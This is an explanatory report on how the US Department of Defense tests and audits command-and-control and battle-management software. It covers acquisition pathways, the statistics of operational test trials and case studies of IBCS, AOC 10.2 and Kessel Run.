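# Testing and Overseeing Military Command Software and AI

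## What are battle-management programs, and how does the Pentagon normally test a new system?

Command and control (C2) covers the people, procedures and systems through which military commanders direct their forces. Battle management is the part of C2 that takes place during a fight, when someone has to decide which sensor should follow which target and which weapon should engage it. A battle-management program buys the software, displays, radios and data links used for this work and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI) functions that sort incoming reports or propose a response.

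In the United States, the buyer is the Department of Defense (DOD), which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025. For fiscal year 2025, DOD asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), its concept for connecting the forces of all the services and allies. The figure is from *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. DOD tests what it buys under rules developed around aircraft, ships and vehicles.

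### From radar to firing order

Military planners use the term mission thread for the steps a force takes to carry out one task, from detection to result. In an invented but ordinary example, a force defends an air base against a cruise missile. A radar operator on the coast sees a return low over the water, with a range, a bearing and a rough speed. As the radar picks up the object on later sweeps, its software joins the returns into a track, a moving point with a number that other people can refer to. An analyst compares the track with flight plans, transponder replies from friendly aircraft and any intelligence about launches in the area. If the object looks hostile, an officer with the authority to do so checks the rules of engagement and declares it a target. A battle manager then looks at what is within reach, say two fighters low on fuel and a ground battery with a full load of interceptors,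 and picks the battery. The order goes out with a track number and a position. The crew fires, and the radar operator checks whether the track disappears. If it doesn't, the battle manager chooses a weapon again.

All of that is C2. The battle management lies in following the track, pairing it with a weapon and directing the engagement. (DOD's formal definition is looser: the management of activities in an operational environment on the basis of commands, direction and guidance.)

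In the kind of operations centre on which DOD still largely relies, the same thread depends on manual copying. The radar picture, the intelligence and the software for writing orders are on three separate screens and do not exchange data, so an analyst reads the track off one display and types it into another. GAO calls this "swivel chair" analysis. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute. If the analyst needs one minute to copy the track into the intelligence system and another to copy the result into the order, the missile has moved 30 kilometres and the position in the order is out of date. A mistyped digit can also make the battery search the wrong part of the sky.

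Better screens would not end the retyping, because the data may carry different classification levels and the systems store them in different structures and formats. Automating the thread therefore requires deciding who may see which data, as well as how to connect the systems. A battle-management program that succeeds at this shows the same track to everyone who needs it, and may have software suggest which weapon to use against which target, for an officer to approve. Most of what DOD has bought in that case lies between the radar and the battery.

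### The conventional sequence

DOD's traditional process for acquiring a large weapon starts with a requirement, in which a service writes down what it needs, such as a battery that can hit a target of a certain size at a certain range. For years the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a board of senior officers, also validated the services' documents. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered the council to stop doing so as far as the law permits. A new joint process replaced the old one on 15 January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the department's school for its buyers.

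Next, the program sets a baseline for the cost, schedule and performance it promises, which the Department of Defense (DOD) and Congress can later use to judge it. Under DOD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs realistic testing, planners should start work while the program office is still writing its acquisition strategy, so that they can push for measurable requirements. They describe all the planned testing in the test and evaluation master plan.

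Developmental testing comes next. Contractors and government engineers look for design faults and check technical performance before production starts. In the example, they would fly targets of known size past the radar and compare the detection range with the specification. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes this from operational testing, in which the government examines whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. DOD uses the term integrated testing when developmental and operational testers plan together and share data. They do this to catch operational problems while the design can still change, and to leave less for the dedicated operational test at the end.

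Before the operational test, the factory builds a small batch in a stage called low-rate initial production. Under the U.S. Code, the batch has three purposes: to supply production-standard units for the test, to establish a production base, and to allow an orderly increase in the production rate after a successful test. Ships and satellites follow a different rule because vessels such as aircraft carriers aren't built in trial batches.

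Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete. In that test, trained operators use a version of the system that represents what the factory will deliver, and they face realistic threats, including cyberattack and electronic interference. DOD's instruction lists mission threads among the sources for test scenarios, so a planner might well write one like the cruise missile case. Contractor employees may not help conduct the test unless DOD also plans to have contractor staff run or maintain the system in combat. A computer simulation or a review of design documents alone does not count as an operational test.

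Afterwards, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". The finding applies to the test article, the specific version that the crew used. DOD may not make its final decision on full-rate production until the congressional defence committees have received the report in exactly the form the Secretary of Defense received it.

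Section 4171 requires the director's report before full-rate production, but the report does not have to be favourable, so DOD can proceed after a bad one. The section also does not forbid using equipment in operations before the full-rate decision. In that case, it requires only that the director deliver the report "as soon as practicable".

Fielding is the last step. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) explains that the Army uses the term to mean both giving equipment to a unit and making sure the unit can operate it.

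The whole sequence is slow, and in June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. GAO attributes delays to optimistic assumptions at the start of programs that testing later exposed, though program offices often blame the problems found in testing. GAO's explanation seems right but incomplete, because the order of the steps also adds to the delay. DOD has traditionally begun testing once requirements and design are largely settled, when faults cost more to fix.

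### What the testers look for

Effectiveness means that a crew can accomplish its mission with the system. A data link that passes every message correctly in a laboratory is not effective if it leaves the battery too little time to fire.

Suitability is whether a unit can use and sustain a system in the field. AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a page on a reference site for acquisition staff, lists more than a dozen elements of suitability, including reliability, maintainability, safety, training and manpower. Interoperability is just one of them, even though battle-management programs exist to provide it. DOD's 2024 instruction gives it more attention, requiring testers to include the supporting systems and units with which the new system will have to exchange information.

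Survivability has three components: susceptibility (how easily an enemy can hit or disrupt the system), vulnerability (how much damage follows) and recoverability (how well the crew can restore it afterwards). The obvious threat to an armoured vehicle is a missile, while the threat to a command post may be jamming or a network intruder.

Live-fire testing uses real munitions or close equivalents to examine the survivability and lethality of systems in combat configuration. It focuses mainly on what happens to the people inside, according to the DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Title 10 requires this testing before full-scale production of major systems and munitions, and DOT&E determines which programs it covers. Live-fire testing clearly applies to a tank, but for software that runs on somebody else's computers, the cyber part of an operational test comes closer to serving the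 same purpose.

### Who tests and who audits

The program office runs the acquisition. Its program manager plans the work, writes the acquisition strategy and reports to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs. A more senior official, the milestone decision authority, approves the strategy and decides when the program may move to its next phase.

Separate organisations in each service do the testing. The Army Test and Evaluation Command handles both developmental and operational tests. The Navy has its Operational Test and Evaluation Force. In the Air Force, the Air Force Test Center mainly does developmental testing, and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center does operational testing. In 1971, Congress began to require reports on operational test results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense then told the services to give operational testing to commands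 independent of both the developers and the eventual users, according to the National Academies, the scientific advisers to the U.S. government. Those commands report directly to their service's chief of staff.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The services run most of the tests, but a major defense acquisition program, one in DOD's costliest class, cannot begin operational testing until the director approves the test plan, including its funding, in writing. The director also decides how many units such a program must buy for the test. This authority is the office's strongest, because its report after testing can only inform a decision. DOT&E still has it, although the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts there in May 2025. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering has a similar supervisory role for developmental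 testing.

Two audit bodies are outside this chain. The DOD Inspector General audits and investigates from within the department. The testing law also gives it one specific duty, which is to review any waiver the director of DOT&E makes of the rule against hiring advisers who worked on the system under test. GAO is outside the department and works for Congress.

Testers check whether a system works when a crew uses it against an enemy, while auditors check whether DOD had good reason to start the program and whether its managers know what they are buying, by when and at what cost. GAO's auditors spent about a year and a half on their 2026 report on the Army's battlefield networks. They read requirements, contract information, budget requests and the Army's own test results, and interviewed officials, but ran no trials themselves. Their two recommendations concerned the fielding schedule and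 the cost estimate.

A system can defeat every threat on the test range while nobody knows what the full fleet will cost, and a well-run program can deliver a system that fails when crews use it, so neither kind of check can replace the other. GAO also cannot force agencies to follow its recommendations. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on test policy, and DOD agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

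### The acquisition pathways

The sequence from requirement to full-rate production is one of six routes, which the Department of Defense (DOD) calls pathways. DOD's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) has offered them to program managers since January 2020. DOD revised the instruction in April 2026, and GAO still counted six pathways that August.

| Pathway | What DOD uses it for |
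|---|---|
| Urgent capability acquisition | Meeting urgent needs in the field in under two years |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Prototyping new systems, or fielding proven technology, within five years |
| Major capability acquisition | Buying large, lasting, military-specific systems through the conventional sequence |
| Software acquisition | Delivering software in repeated releases |
| Defense business systems | Buying finance, logistics, personnel and similar office systems |
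| Acquisition of services | Contracting for work such as construction, maintenance or research |

DOD spends most of its weapons money through the major capability and middle tier pathways. For software, though, the Secretary of Defense named the software pathway as the preferred choice in March 2025, including for the software inside weapon systems. This pathway puts users and testers on the development team.

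Managers may combine pathways or switch between them, as the DAU's *Adaptive Acquisition Framework Pathways* sets out, but splitting a program among several does not exempt it from legal thresholds that apply to the program as a whole. Command programs use this flexibility heavily. The Army, for example, is modernising its battlefield network through four of the six pathways at once. It uses software acquisition for most new purchases, and major capability, middle tier and urgent acquisition for other parts.

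## Why does one acceptance test fit badly when the product is data links and software updates?

The conventional sequence leads up to one operational test, whose result is a good guide to the full purchase only under certain conditions. The factory must keep building the version the crew tested. Someone must have known years earlier what the crew would need. The system must have clear boundaries, so that testers know what to bring to the range, and they must be able to distinguish its effect from that of the equipment around it. The decision after the test must be the last major one. An armoured vehicle meets these conditions reasonably well, but a program that delivers data links and monthly software updates meets none of them fully.

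### The test article does not stay fixed

DOT&E's findings hold for the version that the crew used. With a howitzer this restriction matters little, because the thousandth gun off the line closely resembles the tenth. Software is less stable. McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Software Is Never Done*, a study that Congress ordered from a panel of outside advisers called the Defense Innovation Board, pointed out that engineers produce a new configuration every time they touch the code. On a strict reading, the test report then describes a version that the crew no longer has. (AI functions make this worse, since retraining can change how a model responds even when the code around it stays the same.)

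The 2019 study described how DOD specified software in full, accepted it once it complied, and then upgraded it in blocks, repeating the procedure for each one. DOD opened its software pathway the following year, and some teams were already working much faster. Kessel Run, an Air Force organisation, writes software for the headquarters where staff plan and direct air operations. According to *Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, another advisory panel, Kessel Run said in a December 2021 briefing that it delivered software about once a week on average, and every 3.3 hours when counted across all its applications.

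A conventional test is hard to fit into this pace because it can require dozens of trials. Suppose DOD wants 90 per cent confidence that a command system completes a mission thread correctly at least 95 times in 100. If the true rate were exactly 95 per cent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. Testers need that chance to be no more than 10 per cent, so that a clean run is unlikely to be luck. Solving 0.95ⁿ = 0.10 gives n ≈ 44.9, so they need 45 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need 77 trials in total to support the same claim.

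Forty-five trials is a sensible number for one test of one version. If the program issues an update every month and each update voids the earlier evidence, it would need 540 trials a year. Weekly updates would require 2,340. A trial in which a crew runs the whole cruise missile thread might occupy a range for half a day, so even monthly updates would require 270 days of testing a year, more than a working year. A target of 99 per cent would raise each batch from 45 trials to 230.

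The formula also assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the system will face. Repeating a gearbox test under the same load adds information because the gearbox wears, but software given the same inputs in the same state usually does the same thing, so 45 runs of one scenario may show only that this scenario works. The trials therefore have to differ in the number of tracks, the quality of the radio link, the crew and the enemy's behaviour, which makes each trial more expensive to set up.

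### Nobody knows all the requirements in advance

Testers can judge a system only against written requirements. In 2019, the requirements working group for the study by McQuade and colleagues complained that DOD's process expected officials to predict needs 15 to 20 years ahead. Contractors then divided the approved requirements between hardware and software, often years before anyone wrote code, which ruled out designs that users might later have preferred. Incentives made this worse. Commanders who doubted that improvements would arrive on time asked for everything at once, and program offices froze the list early because they had to defend it in budget debates.

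The enemy also changes over time. The Defense Science Board describes a gap between the threat that officials assume when they write requirements and the one that operational testers use, sometimes years later. In the air base example, a specification might call for software that follows 50 missiles at once, but by the time of the test, the enemy might be sending 200 cheap drones along with them. Software that met the specification would then be inadequate for the crew.

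Kessel Run similarly complained to the board that operational testers often judged its software against old requirements that users had moved on from. This is the developer's account, and developers naturally prefer to be judged against the latest list of user requests. That list is also a flawed standard, because a team that helps choose its goals each month can nearly always meet them.

Some requirements go out of date faster than others. The 2019 working group suggested separating functions that need to vary from those that stay stable. Its example was a receiver, for which the kinds of signal to analyse will change while the space for the antenna will not. The board treats threats similarly. Physics constrains a weapon, so analysts can often define its physical limits early, but its sensors and decision logic change faster and in subtler ways. For battle management, this would mean fixing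 the number of tracks, the permitted delay, the security rules and the hours of service at the start, and leaving the screens and the software's recommendations open to change.

*Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*, a 2023 white paper by a Pentagon testing official, expects fixed performance parameters to give way to "system behaviors" that testers evaluate continuously in a model of the mission. GAO reported in December 2025 that DOD had neither written the idea into policy nor adopted it in practice. The new term settles little, because a tester can fail a system only on a behavior with a measurable threshold. "Shares tracks quickly" and "delivers 99 of 100 tracks within five seconds" both describe behaviors, but only the second has one.

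### The system has no clear boundary

To test a howitzer, the Army brings the gun, its crew, ammunition and the vehicle that tows it. What belongs in the test of a data link is much less obvious. The radar, fighters and battery it connects come from different programs and perhaps different services, and some may still be in development. The Defense Science Board found that test methods designed for a single acquisition "break down" when DOD combines such systems to meet an urgent need. Developmental testers may have no complete set of requirements to check, so the shortfalls appear only in operational testing. Responsibility for testing is also unclear, because each service's testers work on that service's purchases.

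Users work across program boundaries. McQuade and colleagues gave the example of a ship's tactical action officer, who fights the ship using several systems at once, with no single program responsible for the job. DOD's 2024 instruction can require testers to include the other systems a user relies on, but it cannot ensure that the right versions are available on the day of the test.

When systems connect directly to one another, the number of connections grows faster than the number of systems. Connecting 20 systems this way takes 190 interfaces (20 × 19 / 2, since each link joins two systems), and a twenty-first system adds 20 more. The usual remedy is a data layer, a shared store and set of formats through which many applications exchange data. Each system then needs only one adapter to translate between its own format and the shared one, so 20 systems need 20 adapters and a twenty-first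 adds one.

This saves a great deal of engineering, but less testing than one might expect from the numbers. Twenty successful adapter tests show that every system can read and write the shared format, but not that any two systems interpret it the same way. Suppose the radar's adapter fills the time field with the time the radar saw the missile, and the battery's adapter treats it as the time the message arrived. Both adapters pass their tests, but if the message takes ten seconds to arrive, the battery places a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour 2.5 kilometres behind its true position. Testers will find the fault only if they run a thread through both systems.

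The data layer is also a common point of failure. If each of the 190 direct links works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, about two are down at any moment on average, and staff can usually work around them. If a data layer replaces the links and also works 99 per cent of the time, the average number of lost connections is the same, leaving aside faults in the adapters. But the connections now fail together, so all 190 work for most of the year and none work for a total of about 88 hours. An enemy who can bring down the layer may be able to choose when it fails. Backup copies reduce the danger, but testers then have to show that a copy takes over in time and holds the same data.

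DOD has had trouble with shared gateways before. In 2019 its users could reach commercial cloud services only through boundary access points, which McQuade and colleagues called a bottleneck and a "single point of failure". They also said that badly configured or undersized gateways were the norm.

Some planners want a force to go beyond fixed threads and connect whatever sensors and weapons are available at the moment, so that losing one system would not break the thread. The difficulty for testers is again the number of combinations. A thread with four steps, each performed by a different one of 20 systems, allows 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 ordered chains. Most of them make no military sense, but if one in a thousand does, testing each of those roughly 116 threads 45 times would take more than 5,000 trials. The board concluded that testers will probably be unable to "test like you fight"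 in such a force, and expected them to rely heavily on a mix of live and virtual environments.

### Its contribution is hard to separate

Suppose an air defense battery shoots down a cruise missile. The radar detected it early, the software recommended the right weapon, the crew was alert and the interceptor worked. A tester who has to report on the software alone can't tell from this result how much the software contributed, because all four produced it together.

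Failures are also hard to assign to one program. If detection, tracking, weapon choice, the order and the interception each succeed 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole sequence succeeds 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of the time. Every program can meet its own target while the force fails in nearly one attempt in four. A skilled crew can also hide a bad link. If a battle manager notices a frozen track and telephones the battery, the interception succeeds and testers may credit the software.

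Logs solve part of this problem. If every system records when it received and passed on a track, testers can find the step that was slow or broken. The Defense Science Board asked DOD to have new programs build such testability into components and make systems report their own status. This is one of its more useful recommendations for command software, since a log costs little and works in exercises and operations as well as on a range.

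Testers can tell from a log that a step worked, but not how much it helped. New software might save 90 seconds for a battery that has run out of interceptors. The missile still hits the base, so the trial shows no gain, even though the software did what its buyers asked. If the battery were fully loaded, the same 90 seconds might determine whether it stops the missile. Measuring that value takes comparative field experiments, which have their own problems.

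Comparing this year's test results with last year's does not isolate the software's effect, because the other systems have also changed. If each of 20 systems has two versions in service, the force could contain any of more than a million combinations (2²⁰).

### One decision does not end the evaluation

The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) described operational testing under DOD's milestones as support for a decision to pass or fail a system before large-scale procurement. It also cited a 1998 report in which the council proposed treating testing as a continuous process of gathering information. The objection to a single verdict therefore predates all of today's command programs and most of the software practices that now make it pressing.

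A single acceptance test makes sense for hardware because full-rate production commits most of the purchase money, and any undiscovered fault then appears in every unit built. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so it needs no small production batch and has no natural equivalent to the step into full-rate production, to which the law ties the test. The money goes to developers, hosting and support year after year, and each release can introduce a serious fault.

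DOD's rules partly account for this mismatch. The 2020 instruction for the software pathway, as the Defense Science Board summarises it, directs officials not to treat software programs as major defense acquisition programs even when their cost passes the threshold. DOT&E still approves the test plans of programs on its oversight list and assesses the results. At Kessel Run, which was on the list, developers and embedded testers worked on frequent releases while milestone reviews continued on a separate schedule.

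The two groups disagreed about what "done" meant. The program judged itself by whether it met its users' priority needs, and it routinely accepted the risk of putting software into use before formal tests were complete. Faults that users found went into the same queue as those found by testers. The board pointed to work by Poth and colleagues on "levels of done", in which the proof a team must supply depends on the product's risk and the team's maturity. This is sensible for a tool that schedules tanker aircraft, but Kessel Run's applications were not safety-critical, so its experience is weak evidence for releasing software this way when it passes a firing position to a battery.

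### When older evidence still counts

The figure of 540 trials a year assumes the strictest possible rule, that every update invalidates all earlier test evidence. Few engineers would defend that rule. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that design and testing at each stage should use data from earlier stages, including data from the field. The 2006 report's chapter on combining information listed developmental tests, operational tests and training exercises as sources, as the council had already argued for traditional programs in 1998. How much of this evidence remains valid after an update depends on what the update changed.

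Regression tests provide the evidence that is easiest to get. After a change, engineers rerun earlier tests to check that what used to work still works, and a computer can run thousands of them overnight. For message formats, access rules and processing time, a passed regression test is fresh evidence about the new version. The government can run these tests itself only if it has the necessary material. The testing group in the study by McQuade and colleagues argued that contracts should give the government access to source code, build tools and test scripts. A regression suite checks only behaviour that somebody thought to record, often using simulations of connected systems instead of the real ones.

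Modular design can reduce the number of tests that must be repeated after an update. The Defense Science Board recommended dividing software into layers, from the application down through the operating-system interface to the hardware, and controlling the interfaces between them so that engineers can test one layer without disturbing the rest. It also recommended that programs separate safety-critical functions and test them more intensively. If an update then changes only the map application, earlier test results for the messaging service can remain valid. This holds only if the applications are independent in operation as well as in code. A new map that downloads large images may use up the radio capacity needed to send a firing order, even though the software that sends the order has not changed.

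The third method is pooling, in which evaluators count trials of earlier versions towards a claim about the current one, often at a discount. Suppose they judge that a typical monthly update leaves earlier trials with 80 per cent of their value. After an update, 45 earlier trials count as 36, and nine new ones bring the total back to 45. After the first month the program needs nine trials a month, or 108 a year, instead of the 540 it would need if it ran 45 new trials every month.

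This saving depends on the 80 per cent figure, an engineering judgement that the formula cannot check. If an update cuts the true success rate to 70 per cent, nine new trials will almost certainly expose the drop, because all nine would succeed only 4 per cent of the time. If the rate falls from 95 to 90 per cent, all nine will succeed 39 per cent of the time, and the pooled record will still show a success rate of about 95 per cent. A fresh set of 45 trials would miss that decline less than 1 per cent of the time. Pooling can therefore miss a slow decline over many releases, so a program that uses it still needs a full set of new trials from time to time.

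The National Academies took a similar view in 2006. They warned that pooling requires a relevant link between the old data and the new, as well as care and subject expertise, but they expected a "tremendous payoff". Large systems have dozens of measures that testers have to examine in a wide variety of scenarios, so no program has the resources to collect a separate full sample for every combination of measure and scenario.

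For the air base example, a reasonable division might look like this.

| Change | Evidence that can usually stand | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| New layout on one screen | Message delay, uptime, radar and battery performance | Crew speed and errors on that screen |
| New version of one application, same interfaces | Tests of the other applications | Regression tests, network load, threads that use the application |
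| New shared data format | Tests of radar and interceptor hardware | All the adapters and the main threads between them |
| New enemy jamming or tactics, no new code | Checks of basic functions | Crewed trials under the new conditions |
| Expansion from one unit to many | Functions of each application | Load, delay and recovery at the larger scale |

The last two rows are easy to overlook because the version number would not change in either case, so a rule that requires new tests only after new code would miss both.

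Operational evaluations could also rely more on developmental evidence. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* proposes counting validated developmental test results towards operational findings earlier in a system's life. That works where the test conditions match operational use. Encryption speed is the same whoever measures it, but a contractor's engineer completing a task in 20 seconds is little evidence of how quickly a tired lieutenant would do it.

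Security officials have already moved some of their scrutiny from the product to the process. The security group in the 2019 study recommended that they examine the tools and procedures a team uses to build software, then let later releases into use as long as the process stays intact and somebody monitors the result. Kessel Run works under such an approval, which DOD calls a continuous authority to operate. The approval is a good reason to trust that each release went through its security scans, but it provides no evidence about whether a battle manager will understand a new screen.

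### What ordinary tests can still settle

A program in trouble can use these difficulties as an excuse. If requirements must stay flexible, the system's boundary must stay open and nobody can isolate its contribution, then no result can count as failure. Conventional program offices already tend to blame testing for delays that GAO attributes to the offices' own optimism. Software managers who object to a test may have a sound technical point, or they may not know what they are building. An evaluator can tell which by asking what result would make them stop a release.

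Many of the faults in a command system are also ordinary, and cyber security is the best example. The testing group that worked with McQuade and colleagues wrote that operational tests had turned up many cyber faults that "should not require an operational environment to discover". Those faults remained until the expensive final test because nobody had looked for them properly earlier. According to GAO, DOD policy now requires repeated cyber testing throughout the life of every program, but it requires iterative plans for testing in general only on the software pathway.

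The same applies to delay, which a tester can time. A requirement that 99 of 100 tracks reach the battery within five seconds under a stated level of jamming is as testable as the range of a gun. A promise of 99.9 per cent uptime allows just under nine hours of failure a year, which a server can record. To measure operator error, testers can have ten crews enter the same orders and count the wrong digits. Training can be checked too. The Defense Science Board cites a finding in DOT&E's 2022 annual report that training for an Army command-post system had not prepared soldiers to make full use of its advanced features. Testers can make all these measurements without agreement on where the joint network ends.

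The parts of a complex system still need their own tests. The board describes how developers of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, hurried past structured component tests and went straight to flights of complete missiles, most of which failed. A command program that waits for a large joint exercise to find out whether its adapters work would be making the same mistake. But component tests cannot replace threads with real crews and equipment, as the two time fields in the adapter example show.

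A computer can repeat 540 message trials in minutes, so a program should run them on every release. The burden calculated earlier comes from trials that need crews, ranges and live transmitters. For those trials, the program has to decide, and justify in writing, how much of last month's evidence still holds.

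## What happened when command systems went through conventional testing?

When DOD tested command software in the past, testers usually reached a clear verdict, which is surprising if such software really resists a single acceptance test. The worst decisions came just before the test, when officials sent in a system that was not ready, or just after it, when they fielded one that had failed.

GAO's *Major Automated Information Systems* (2013) compared 14 large DOD software programs with their own targets. Eight had met their performance targets, five had not, and one had no data. Only a few of the 14 were command systems, so following individual command programs through their tests is a better check.

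### The Army's air defense network

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) does much of what the battle manager in the air base example needs. It connects Patriot radars and launchers with Sentinel surveillance radars over one network and gives crews a single picture of the air from which to direct engagements. In 2015, staff from Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, used it to defeat missile threats in two test firings at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

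Soldiers then operated the system in a limited user test from March to May 2016, an early operational test before the decision to start production. According to DOT&E's annual report, crews ran the system for three 72-hour periods and took part in two missile flight tests and further events that connected real equipment to simulations. The system fell far short of its reliability target.

| Measure | Required | Result |
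|---|---|---|
| Chance of running 72 hours without a failure that aborts the system | 90% | 6% |
| Average time between such failures, as a condition for entering the test | 31 hours | 6 to 8 hours |
| Time an operations center runs before a failure makes it ineffective | Up to 446 hours | Up to 16 hours |

The Army went ahead without meeting the entry condition, although DOT&E had warned that the system was immature. The condition was also lenient. If failures come at a constant rate, a system that averages 31 hours between failures has about a 10 per cent chance of running for 72 hours without one (e^(−72/31)), and commanders required a 90 per cent chance.

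The soldiers also found problems that a reliability figure would not show. Workstations lagged and froze during missions, and the median repair took about 13 minutes, in which time the missile in the air base example would fly 195 kilometres. For most of the long runs, the screens showed several false tracks when a single target aircraft was flying. The system could not work effectively over Link 16, a tactical data network it had to share with other forces, and this was its first attempt to exchange data with the Marine Corps' air operations center. In surveys, 40 per cent of operators complained of poor training.

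Three runs of 72 hours were more than enough to expose this system's unreliability, though too few to prove a 90 per cent success rate. A system with a 6 per cent chance of finishing each run would finish all three about once in 4,600 attempts. To be 90 per cent confident of a 90 per cent success rate, testers would need 22 runs without a failure, or 66 days of continuous operation, by the same arithmetic that gave 45 trials for a 95 per cent claim.

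DOT&E called the software "neither mature nor stable". The test method worked, but the Army used it too early. In February 2016, a month before soldiers began the operational test, the program already had 32 open problem reports in the two most severe classes.

A new version of the software showed numerous faults in a July 2016 test. In August the Army put the production decision, planned for that November, on hold until Northrop Grumman had fixed the software. Defense News' *Army falls behind with new anti missile command system* (2017) reports that, after weeks of questions from the newspaper, an Army spokesman said more testing with soldiers would let the service correct the problems and set a new production date.

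That took four years. In the second user test, from July to September 2020, crews again ran the system for long periods, first against simulated threats and then against live aircraft. They also took part in two more missile flight tests, practised packing up and setting up the equipment, and faced a team of simulated cyber attackers. Pandemic travel restrictions kept DOT&E from observing any of it. The Army approved initial production that November. DOT&E's report for that decision is classified, so there is no public figure to compare with the 6 per cent.

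The initial operational test, required before full-rate production, also ran into problems. According to DOT&E's fiscal year 2022 chapter on the wider program, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the Army split the test into two phases in January 2022 because it knew the software still had faults. Crews found more faults in the first phase, from January to March. Programmers then changed the software, and the second phase ran from August to October.

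The test combined simulated air battles that put the software under heavy load, live aircraft standing in for enemy ones, and firings of real missiles at real targets, according to MilitarySpot's *Tests begin on Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense System*. In a 2022 event, soldiers had to carry out the whole sequence, much like the thread at the air base, against a stand-in for a ground-launched cruise missile. DVIDS, the U.S. military's own media service, reported a hit in *AIAMD System Successfully Intercepts Target in Missile Defense Flight Test* (2022).

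In the 2023 edition of *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, DOT&E judged the test itself adequate, but its findings on the system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability are again classified. In April 2023, the program received approval for full-rate production and a conditional release of the equipment to one test battalion in the United States. DOT&E still wanted the Army to finish correcting the faults and demonstrate the corrections.

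The public evidence that IBCS now works is therefore indirect. The law would have allowed full-rate production after an unfavourable report, and the Army had already committed money. In December 2021, before the first phase, it gave Northrop Grumman a production deal worth up to $1.4 billion for up to 160 systems, Defense Daily reported. The Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, said in October 2022 that things were going "really well", according to DefenseScoop, but testing was still under way. Outsiders can say with confidence, however, that the 2016 test stopped an unready system from going into production on schedule.

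### Air Operations Center 10.2

Air operations centers are the headquarters for which Kessel Run now writes software. The version then in use, 10.1, combined 43 applications maintained by different offices and was becoming harder to integrate and secure. In 2007 the Air Force chose a successor, 10.2, which was to bring 48 applications into a single system through shared services. Development began in earnest in 2013, again with Northrop Grumman.

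The DoD Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center–Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017) shows how the estimates, in millions of dollars, changed in three years.

| | 2013 estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 375 | 745 |
| Procurement | 439 | 434 |
| Operation and support | 1,896 | 2,396 |
| Total | 2,710 | 3,575 |

The decision to start production slipped three years, from January 2016 to January 2019. The auditors said this was mainly because the Air Force had underestimated how complex the work was and the contractor had too few people with the right skills. The contractor's team began with nine people and grew slowly to 40, and it assembled each software build by hand, which was slow and introduced errors. The program office did not control many of the 48 applications, so it could not simply change the code when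 two of them failed to exchange data.

Testing exposed these problems fairly early. The government sent the contractor formal warnings, known as cure notices, in September 2014 and September 2015. DOT&E reported that the Air Force stopped the second phase of developmental testing, held in February and March 2016, at the half-way point because of the number and severity of the faults. The Air Force also cancelled the operational assessment planned alongside it. The 10.2 upgrade never reached an initial operational test, so its failure isn't evidence against that kind of test.

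In May 2017 the auditors made no recommendations, because the Air Force had already restructured the program to test more often and make the government the lead integrator. But according to DOT&E, the Senate Armed Services Committee had refused the program's funding request the month before. The Air Force cancelled the contract in July 2017 and the program in January 2018.

In a later budget document, the U.S. Air Force blamed "lengthy legacy acquisition methodologies" that meant years of waiting before any delivery. This explanation has some merit, since more than eight years passed between choosing the upgrade and the abandoned test, and a team that has to give users a working release every few months finds its integration faults sooner. DOT&E also asked the Air Force to look for new operational test approaches that would suit agile software. But a different acquisition route would not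 have given the program office control of other people's applications or provided its contractor with more engineers.

Outside applications caused problems in small releases too. The Air Force was updating the old system, 10.1, in much smaller steps, and in late 2015 its testers judged one of these updates not operationally effective. Three faults of the most severe class were in software from outside suppliers. One filled the shared picture with so many stray tracks that operators could not use it to monitor electronic warfare threats. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which was responsible for that application, did not supply a usable fix. The board that controls the system's configuration recommended fielding the update anyway because it considered the faulty new version better than the old one.

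That may well have been the right decision for crews who had to work with one or the other. It also means that the test produced a clear result for a command system built from software that others had developed, and that officials knew what they were accepting.

### What testers could say about Kessel Run

Kessel Run took over the job of replacing the old system, and its product for the centers is called Block 20. In 2020 the Air Force told DOT&E that it would run a full operational test once Block 20 could do enough to replace 10.1.

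DOT&E's fiscal year 2024 chapter, *Air Operations Center*, records no dedicated operational test of Block 20. DOD rules require a software program to have a DOT&E-approved test strategy before it enters its execution phase, but the Air Force let Block 20 enter that phase in October 2021, and the program still had no approved strategy. DOT&E had too little data to comment on Block 20's effectiveness, suitability or resistance to cyberattack. The centers still relied mainly on the 10.1 system.

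Crews were using Block 20 in the meantime, and Kessel Run revised it in response to their comments. Independent testers observed two usability assessments run by the program office and saw the software in use during a major exercise. None of these events was designed to support conclusions about the software's operational performance. At one center, a cyber team attacked the old system but could not attack Block 20, which was also installed there, because of operational constraints and administrators' decisions.

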